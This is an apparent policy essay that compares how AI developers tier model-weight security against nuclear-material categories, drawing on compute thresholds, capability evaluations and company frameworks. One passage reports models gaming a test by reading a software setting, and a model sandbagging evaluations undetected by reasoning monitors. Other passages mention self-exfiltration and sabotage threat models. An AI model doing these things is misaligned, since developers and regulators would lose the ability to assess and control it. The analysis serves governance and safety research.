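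SAFE-AI and the EU rules cover only general-purpose models. For example, the Commission says a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is outside its rules if it can only simulate weather or physical systems. A specialised model for designing viruses might be outside them for the same reason. A compute scheme could add a row for biological models with a lower threshold, much as the nuclear table has separate rows for plutonium and uranium. Someone would first have to judge, by some means other than compute, how dangerous those models are.

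### Why compute does not add up

A thief who steals 1 kg of plutonium from each of two sites has 2 kg and can melt the pieces together. This is why regulators add up smaller amounts, and why the NRC needs a formula quantity. Models do not combine in this way. Training compute measures the computation used to produce each set of weights, so stealing two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each gives the thief two models of about the same ability, not one model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

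The harm from a theft also doesn't grow with the number of copies stolen, because a thief with one copy of a model can make more. Extra copies do make theft more likely, since they give the thief more places to try. By contrast, a thief who already has nine kilograms of plutonium still gains by stealing a tenth.

Adding up the training compute of all the models at a site would put the wrong sites in the top tier. A research group with 200 small models of 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and need protection against states, even though its models might all be harmless. SAFE-AI avoids this because it grades developers by the size of their individual training runs, not by their combined compute.

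There are partial exceptions. Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, and the Commission then adds together the compute used to train the originals. Merging the two stolen models would give an official total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the merged model would not necessarily be as good as a single model trained with that much compute. Different models may also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a general model can guide a novice through using a specialised biological one. A roll-up rule for such pairs would have to be based on what the models can do, because their training compute doesn't show whether they complement each other.

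### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still defend the thresholds as a first filter. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes much more time and money than estimating its compute. Most models are far below any proposed threshold, so a regulator can concentrate on the few above it. The Commission takes roughly this position. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present, and lets developers and officials correct the result in individual cases.

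An earlier proposal also combined compute with a judgement about harm. The *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, set 10²⁶ FLOP as the trigger for its third safety level and described that level as covering systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The defence seems right for a large general-purpose model before training, when there is nothing to test and the developer has to choose a building. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could prepare strong protection and relax it if later tests showed the model was harmless. The defence doesn't work for SAFE-AI as published, which uses compute to set the final tier and has no later test.

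It is also easier to correct a filter that wrongly includes a harmless model than one that misses a dangerous model. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has an incentive to object, because the extra duties cost money. Nobody has a similar incentive to report a dangerous model below it. The Commission could still classify such a model as high-risk, but someone might have stolen the weights by then. A filter used to decide which models need protection from theft should therefore probably have a low threshold, even if that means testing many harmless models.

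The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another US think tank, suggests instead applying rules for advanced AI to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, and giving less weight to the features of each model. A company's spending can sensibly be added up, unlike the compute of separate models. A spending threshold would cover a large developer's distilled models and any it had improved with little compute after the main training run. It could still miss a small biology company, and it would not separate a large developer's models that need SL4 from those that need only SL2.

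## Capability thresholds and evaluation results as the measure that sets the tier

Separating a large developer's dangerous models from its harmless ones requires finding out what each model can do. Of the twelve AI companies that had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, nine tried to do this with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

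### From a route to harm to a tier

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible route from the AI model to severe harm. It identifies the attacker, the attacker's goal and what makes that goal difficult to achieve today. METR found that the most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For biological weapons, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes long processes that take knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have steps where attackers get stuck. An AI model that could only answer isolated factual questions would give an attacker little help.

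The developer then states the ability that would make the route feasible. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is similar.

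The help a model gives has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those of 2023. Fixing the date stops the threshold from rising as AI models become ordinary tools. But it also means the threshold does not depend on whether a thief could download an equally good model for free. The US export rule of January 2025 did take this into account.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so each test covers part of the process or a harmless task that resembles it. Some tests use exam questions or laboratory protocols with hidden errors. In others, the model carries out long tasks with software tools, or specialists talk with it to see whether it gives dangerous help.

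An uplift trial resembles the real threat more closely than a quiz does. One group of people makes a plan with the model's help, and another makes one using only the internet. Anthropic runs such trials because a quiz can show what a model knows but not how much it adds to the most accessible alternative. The trials are harder to run than quizzes. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it covered.

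During a test, the developer tries to elicit the model's full capabilities. Anthropic gives the model search tools and specialised software, studies its failures and rewrites the prompts to avoid them. Where it can, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests. This is the right version for assessing the risk from theft, because a thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

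Finally, the developer compares the result with the threshold. Because the tests are imperfect, it sets the cut-off below the level it considers dangerous, which leaves a safety margin. For some tests in 2025, Anthropic used two cut-offs. A score below the lower one helped "rule out" that the model had crossed the threshold, and a score above the upper one helped "rule in" that it had. A score in between required more testing.

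### How this compares with attractiveness

Capability thresholds are closer to the US Department of Energy's attractiveness levels than to the IAEA's table, because thresholds and attractiveness levels both grade how useful a stolen item would be for a specified harm. Attractiveness levels depend on how much work the thief would still have to do, while capability thresholds depend on how much of the attacker's work the model could do.

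An attractiveness level leaves out the thief's skill, and that omission caused much of the dispute over diluted plutonium. Capability thresholds usually specify it. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns help for novices, while CBRN-4, the next one up, concerns substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Having both thresholds matters because a model can be very useful to a novice and almost useless to a government laboratory. The second threshold requires its own tests, since results for novices are weak evidence about experts.

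A model also holds many abilities in one file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, rates it Critical, the company's top level, for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. A thief who copies the weights gets every ability, so the most dangerous one has to determine the protection, much as the stricter category determines it at a Department of Energy site with both uranium and plutonium.

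### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, including stronger protection for the weights, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 capability threshold not to need these safeguards, but it did better on biological tests than earlier models, so Anthropic decided to have them ready for its next leading model.

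Anthropic tested Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. These are the main CBRN-3 results from the system card for the two models.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
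| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Complete success for at least one disease agent | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level on three |

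In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic considered the result too close to count as a pass. The statistics support that caution. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 percentage points for both the control and Opus 4 groups. If this is the standard deviation among about nine people, the ratio of 2.53 has a standard error of roughly 0.5, and the true value could easily be above the cut-off of 2.8.

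The trial also could not have reached the upper cut-off. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. (Anthropic gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was out of reach too if it means the gap between the two scores.)

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off on one virology task and between the lower and upper cut-offs on the other. It scored well below the cut-off on the weapons questions and slightly behind Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The virology questions with images were no longer informative, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but still made errors that would have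 caused many attackers to fail.

Anthropic could not rule out from mixed evaluation results that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, so the precautionary rule in its policy required the stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Sonnet 4 also fell between the cut-offs on both virology tasks, and its uplift trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic still ruled out CBRN-3, mainly because the trial showed less uplift and Deloitte found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4. That decision may well have been correct, but the strictness of a "protect unless ruled out" rule depends on how much evidence the company considers enough.

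The evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 was weaker. One specialist talked with Opus 4 for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. A set of creative biology questions had no clear cut-off. The models scored clearly below the lower cut-off on four of six computational tasks, and some answers turned out to be available in the literature. Anthropic still believed the model was far from the threshold.

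### Biological and cyber results in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now both treat their leading models as past the novice threshold in biology, and the next threshold is harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold it now calls CB-1, for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, for help with novel ones. It described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

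Anthropic then changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. By the company's own description, Mythos 5 would probably have met the old threshold.

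There is a case for the new version, since "significantly help" is vague and scarce expertise is probably what holds most attackers back. But a threshold that changes when models reach it is a poor basis for comparing tiers from year to year. By contrast, the 2 kg threshold for plutonium has not changed since at least 1993.

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that the conclusion might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no independent check.

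OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored above the cut-offs on three of four tests for the novice threshold. Astra scored below the cut-offs on all four current tests for the Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. On one of these, predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra's best score was 0.40 and the cut-off was 0.60. OpenAI based that cut-off partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said that setting it was difficult.

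Cyber capabilities have crossed a higher threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for them at all. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks. A model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal, also qualifies. (A hardened system has extra defences against attack.)

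On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It began to strengthen the protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided that the model did meet the threshold. As with Opus 4, the developer added safeguards before it knew whether the model met the threshold, but this time it decided in less than four weeks.

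The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

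OpenAI still had to interpret its own threshold, because two products are not obviously "many" systems, and it chose the higher tier. The measurement was unusually good, however, because testers can run a cyberattack and see whether it works, which nobody can safely do with a biological weapon. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

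### Evaluations as measurements

An assay measures how much of each isotope a sample contains. The composition barely changes between measurements, and the laboratory can establish its error by measuring reference samples of known composition. If the error is 1% and the result is 1.90 kg of plutonium, for example, the true mass is probably between 1.88 and 1.92 kg, and the batch is in Category II. Developers have no reference models with a known ability to help build weapons, so they cannot establish the error of an evaluation this way.

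OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Allowing more attempts can also raise a score considerably. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. In its cyber tests it allowed 30 attempts, which also makes sense because an attacker can try each one. The appropriate score therefore depends partly on whether the attacker can tell which attempts succeed.

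The way refusals are scored can also change which side of a cut-off a model falls on. In an OpenAI test of the practical knowledge needed for work with biological threats, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%, which was below the 80% cut-off. OpenAI then counted the 16 refused questions as correct to get an upper bound of 90%. The non-profit SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 of 44, or 86%.

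Testers also limit how long a model can work. In a task on designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 had one million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50, while the humans had two to three hours. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and recommends showing how the score changes with a larger budget. Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours with up to 64 helper agents, so a short test could have missed that ability.

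A test saturates, and stops being informative, once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and later scored clearly above them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the novice threshold and has already retired two older cyber tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

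A saturated test is like a scale that cannot read above 1 kg. The scale can show that a batch of nuclear material weighs at least 1 kg, but not whether it weighs enough for Category I. If a developer has to show that a model is below a capability threshold and the tests have saturated, the developer must either find harder tests or move the model up a tier.

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. In response, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memory alone cannot explain its results.

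Measuring plutonium does not change it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim models used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct, and this kind of clue could raise a score.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which would be an especially harmful error because it would put a dangerous model in too low a tier. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning. In most of these experiments, OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. OpenAI tracks how often a model's written reasoning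 mentions grading or monitoring, but this misses anything the model doesn't write down.

### How large the margin should be

The right margin depends on what over-protection and under-protection would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given its score. Let *C* be the yearly cost of stronger protection, and *U* the yearly loss that this protection would be expected to prevent if the model has crossed. Stronger protection is worthwhile when

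*p* × *U* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *U*.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Stronger protection costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points. The theft of a model above the threshold would do $50 billion of harm. *U* is then 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, and the developer should use the stronger protection whenever *p* exceeds 5%.

Suppose the threshold corresponds to 80 points on a test, and incomplete elicitation lowers scores by 10 points on average. If this gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, there is a 5% chance that it exceeds about 26 points. With a 26-point margin, any model that scores above 54 should get the stronger protection.

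| Harm from theft | Standard deviation of the gap | Protect if *p* exceeds | Margin | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 10 points | 50% | 10 points | 70 |
| $50 billion | 10 points | 5% | 26 points | 54 |
| $500 billion | 10 points | 0.5% | 36 points | 44 |
| $50 billion | 5 points | 5% | 18 points | 62 |

Raising the harm tenfold, from $50 billion to $500 billion, adds 10 points to the margin, while halving the spread of the gap removes 8 points. In this example, better testing helps about as much as knowing the harm to within a factor of ten, and is probably easier to achieve.

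The assumed distribution is the weak point, because nobody observes a model's true ability and the average gap and its spread are therefore guesses. Developers could improve these guesses by retesting old models with newer methods and recording how far the scores rise. If very large gaps are more common than in a normal distribution, which seems likely for a model that can hide its abilities, the margin should be wider than the one in the table.

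### The lack of agreed methods

Setting tiers by evaluation results is easier for a company grading its own models than for a government that has to treat companies alike. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal law, which would require a government evaluation before release. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and CBRN capabilities, let alone loss of control or AI self-improvement. Under the proposal, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on it.

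The virology questions with images show how far apart companies can be even when they share a test. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use SecureBio's questions and the same data on human experts. Anthropic set its cut-off at the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI set its own at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would have crossed one company's line and not the other's. (Astra scored 56%, so the difference no longer matters for the most capable models.)

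Companies can take precautions without agreeing on how to test for a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether their models had reached one, but they chose to do so after running demanding tests. A less careful company could run easier tests and sincerely report that its model was below the threshold. Without an agreed method, a regulator would struggle to show that the company was wrong.

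A better reply is that the law can begin with the parts that already exist. Khan considers disclosure the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's proposal, because companies' published policies, California's law and the EU's code offer templates. Disclosure would let outsiders compare cut-offs, attempts and budgets, a necessary step towards common methods. Cyber tests could probably come first, since a working attack is hard to dispute.

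Anthropic's recent choices suggest that it also sees limits to using capability thresholds as a legal test. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed a revenue or research spending limit. It said only that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense over time. Since February 2026, its own policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses particular thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single cut-off would miss, but it gives a regulator less to check.

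## How developers tie capability tiers to security levels

Most developers decide for themselves how strongly to guard a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Their published policies contain AI's closest equivalent to *r(h)*, the rule that assigns each tier of hazard a required level of protection. The best-known policies, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would require quite different protection for the same model.

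The documents vary in age. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, 16 months after the first, so the levels given here may have changed since. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

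### Anthropic's plan and its advice to others

Anthropic's policy has a table with four thresholds. For each, it lists the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and the steps every leading developer should take. Anthropic does not promise to take the second set of steps if other developers do not.

The first is the novice threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, at which Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it adopted for Claude Opus 4. Its advice to the industry on theft is limited mainly to precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of outside applications and software updates.

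Anthropic said in March 2025 that ASL-3 is meant to make weights highly secure against attackers who do not work for a state. In May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect, despite the matching number.

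Anthropic explained the change by saying that novices become dangerous when large numbers of them can use a model without its safeguards. The company thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round those safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. This reasoning makes sense if the thief keeps the model private. But a thief could also post the weights online, giving everyone an unguarded copy, and the developer could not recall the published file the way it can patch a jailbreak.

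The second threshold covers help with new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's perhaps few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic itself again plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of misuse. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

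The third threshold concerns AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. It carries no security level against outside thieves, but protecting the weights still matters because a model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places model weight security among the "blocking interventions" for this threat.

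The fourth threshold is the automation of AI research. A company's models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is probably doubling the speed of progress, by which Anthropic means two years of progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and a year at double speed would bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

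At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and have AI systems search them for threats. It advises the industry to go much further. It says a developer should be able to argue that even thieves backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that controls should also bind the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive.

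Anthropic expects a model that could automate AI research to require roughly SL4. That looks too low, because such a model is an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind matches its capability thresholds directly to RAND's security levels. Its 2025 framework recommends security generally aligned with SL2 for models that give serious help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, or with high-impact cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google. These levels are minimums, and Google may well exceed them.

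OpenAI uses its own two capability tiers, High and Critical. It does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, even if it never intends to release the model. OpenAI protects the weights of High models with controls that include layered defences, restricted access and audits, but it does not match these controls to RAND levels. The 2025 framework did not define a security standard for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had one.

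That helps explain why OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, the first model to reach Critical. Leaving a top tier undefined is less risky if developers must stop until someone defines it.

OpenAI uses a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a brief secondary account, mentions encryption of unreleased weights and approval by several people for sensitive actions. Neither measure is specific enough to identify a RAND level.

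The table compares the three policies. For Anthropic, "plan" means what the company intends to do and "advice" means what it recommends for the industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help novices make known biological weapons | Plan: ASL-3. Advice: precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2 | High |
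| Help experts make new biological weapons | Plan: at least ASL-3. Advice: roughly SL4 | SL2 (no separate tier) | Critical |
| Give strong help with cyberattacks | No threshold | SL2 | High |
| Attack many hardened systems without human help | No threshold | SL2 (no separate tier) | Critical |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | Plan: security research and comprehensive logs. Advice: roughly SL4 | SL3, or SL4 if it can fully automate the work | High or Critical, depending on the degree |

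### One model under three policies

A hypothetical model can guide a biology graduate through making a known disease agent, but adds little to what experts can do. It also finds software flaws and writes working attacks for a skilled user, though it cannot break into hardened systems by itself. It does not greatly speed up AI research.

At Anthropic, the model's biological ability requires ASL-3, which means strong protection of the weights against criminals but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Its cyber ability adds no security requirement because no threshold covers it. At Google DeepMind, each ability requires SL2, and the level stays the same when a model has both. At OpenAI, the model is High in two categories and needs the High controls before release.

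The gap between Anthropic and Google is large, although ASL-3 does not correspond exactly to a RAND level. If ASL-3 is close to SL3 against outsiders, Anthropic's minimum is meant to stop thieves with up to a hundred times the budget that SL2 is designed for.

If further training let the model attack hardened systems without help, OpenAI would move it to Critical and tighten security during development. Google's 2025 framework would still recommend SL2, and Anthropic's policy would still call for ASL-3 because of the model's biology capabilities. If the model instead learned to help experts design new pathogens, Anthropic would advise the industry to use roughly SL4 but would itself commit only to protection at least as strong as before.

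### Why the answers differ

The companies could agree on what this model can do and still protect it differently, because they disagree about how theft leads to harm. That disagreement concerns *r(h)* rather than *h*.

Google chose SL2 for its biological weapons tier, which concerns people with low to medium resources, because it reasoned that the least resourced of them are unlikely to be able to steal a model's weights. Those who could, mainly states, have less need of the model's help. Anthropic makes a similar argument about jailbreaks. Both companies assume that the novices who would misuse a stolen model are not the ones who would steal it.

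That assumption would fail if a capable thief sold or leaked the model to someone less capable. AI may also weaken it, because a novice with a good hacking model can attempt thefts that used to take a professional. Nuclear material gives a thief no such help. The example model has both abilities, and neither Google nor Anthropic requires stronger protection for the combination.

Google assigns the highest security levels to automated AI research, and Anthropic advises the same, because rival states and large companies with plenty of chips would gain most from stealing such a model, and many of them can mount serious operations. A thief could also use the model to develop other dangerous abilities, so the harm is harder to limit to one kind of weapon.

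Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is harder to explain. Its policy covers only catastrophic risks, which it describes as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic may think that cyberattacks rarely reach that scale. OpenAI evidently thinks that a model able to attack many hardened systems could do that much harm, since it gave cyber capability a Critical tier.

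The policies also differ in how much they fix in advance. Google names a security level, while Anthropic asks for a convincing argument about the risk and guesses that this will require SL4. The level required depends on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If every leading state joined such a regime, developers would not have to guard their weights against one another, and the recommended level could fall even if the models stayed the same. By contrast, states that belong to the Convention must still protect Category I nuclear material at the Category I level.

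### Five other developers

The frameworks that five other large companies published in 2025 mostly say less about weights. (Some of these may also have changed since.)

Microsoft came closest to the three above. It promised to protect models with high-risk capabilities against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which sounds like SL3. It acknowledged that security for its critical tier still needed more work.

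Meta had released many models openly, so its main decision was whether to release a model. It would not release a high-risk model and would limit access to a core research team. For a critical-risk model, it would stop development and protect the weights as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The second condition is unusual because it seems to allow weaker protection when full protection would cost too much. Under the nuclear rules, a facility that cannot afford Category I protection for its plutonium has to give up the plutonium.

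xAI used one standard for all its critical model information, which was to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who did not work for a state. This is uniform rather than graded protection. Amazon set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and described its security practices in general terms without a separate level for each threshold. NVIDIA would at first restrict the weights of a model with frontier capabilities to essential staff.

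Microsoft would therefore protect the example model against most criminals and insiders, and xAI would protect it against non-state attackers. Meta would probably keep it from the public. Amazon's and NVIDIA's frameworks do not specify which attackers the defence must stop, so an outsider could not tell how strong the protection had to be.

### How complete the frameworks are

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

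The median score was 18%, and the range was 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the immaturity of the science only partly explains the low scores. The researchers found that developers generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or name the capabilities at which they would pause development.

The researchers class the security of weights as containment. The criteria cover whether each risk threshold has a matching containment standard, and whether the company can show beforehand that its measures will meet that standard. This is close to testing whether the company has a usable *r(h)*. Judging by the example model, many companies seem to lack one, even where their thresholds are fairly clear.

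The scores measure policy documents rather than protection, so a company with excellent security could score badly because its policy is vague, while a company that ignored its own detailed policy could score well. The total also depends on how much each criterion counts, and a reader who cares mainly about theft might choose a very different weighting. But for model weights in particular, a vague policy is a defect, because outsiders can rarely inspect the security itself and have little else to judge by.

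### Protection that depends on rivals

All three main policies leave room to do less if competitors do less. Google describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to announce any such change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

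Anthropic changed its policy more than the other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped that unilateral commitment, so it no longer had to stop if it could not meet its own standard.

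What remains are three promises about specific situations, two of which include a delay.

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one, it will delay work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.
- If strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
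- If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if at least one close competitor has weak protection. This is probably the most likely situation, given how many companies are building advanced models. It is also the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

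Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force for theft, because a thief who wants a dangerous model can target whichever company has the weakest security. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year. If these chances are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the combined risk falls only to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or 35%. If all five cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 5%.

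But by the same figures, acting alone can still be worthwhile. If the theft of such a model would do $50 billion of harm, lowering the yearly risk by about six percentage points prevents roughly $3 billion of expected harm a year, far more than the $50 million that stronger protection cost in the earlier example. Guarding weights also doesn't require a company to stop training. So the collective action problem is a reasonable objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to securing weights alone. The exception is security that slows research almost as much as a pause would, as SL5 might.

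Critics mainly object to developers judging themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument, and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He says a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He accepts that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

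Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. It now also requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as risky. In 2023, Anthropic had ruled out moving a model to a lower tier on such grounds.

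I think the critics are right about weights in one respect. A fixed rule such as "SL4 before training continues" is crude, but an auditor could check it and employees could point to it. The new policy gives them a recommendation the company may decline to follow, at the tier where following it would be most expensive.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

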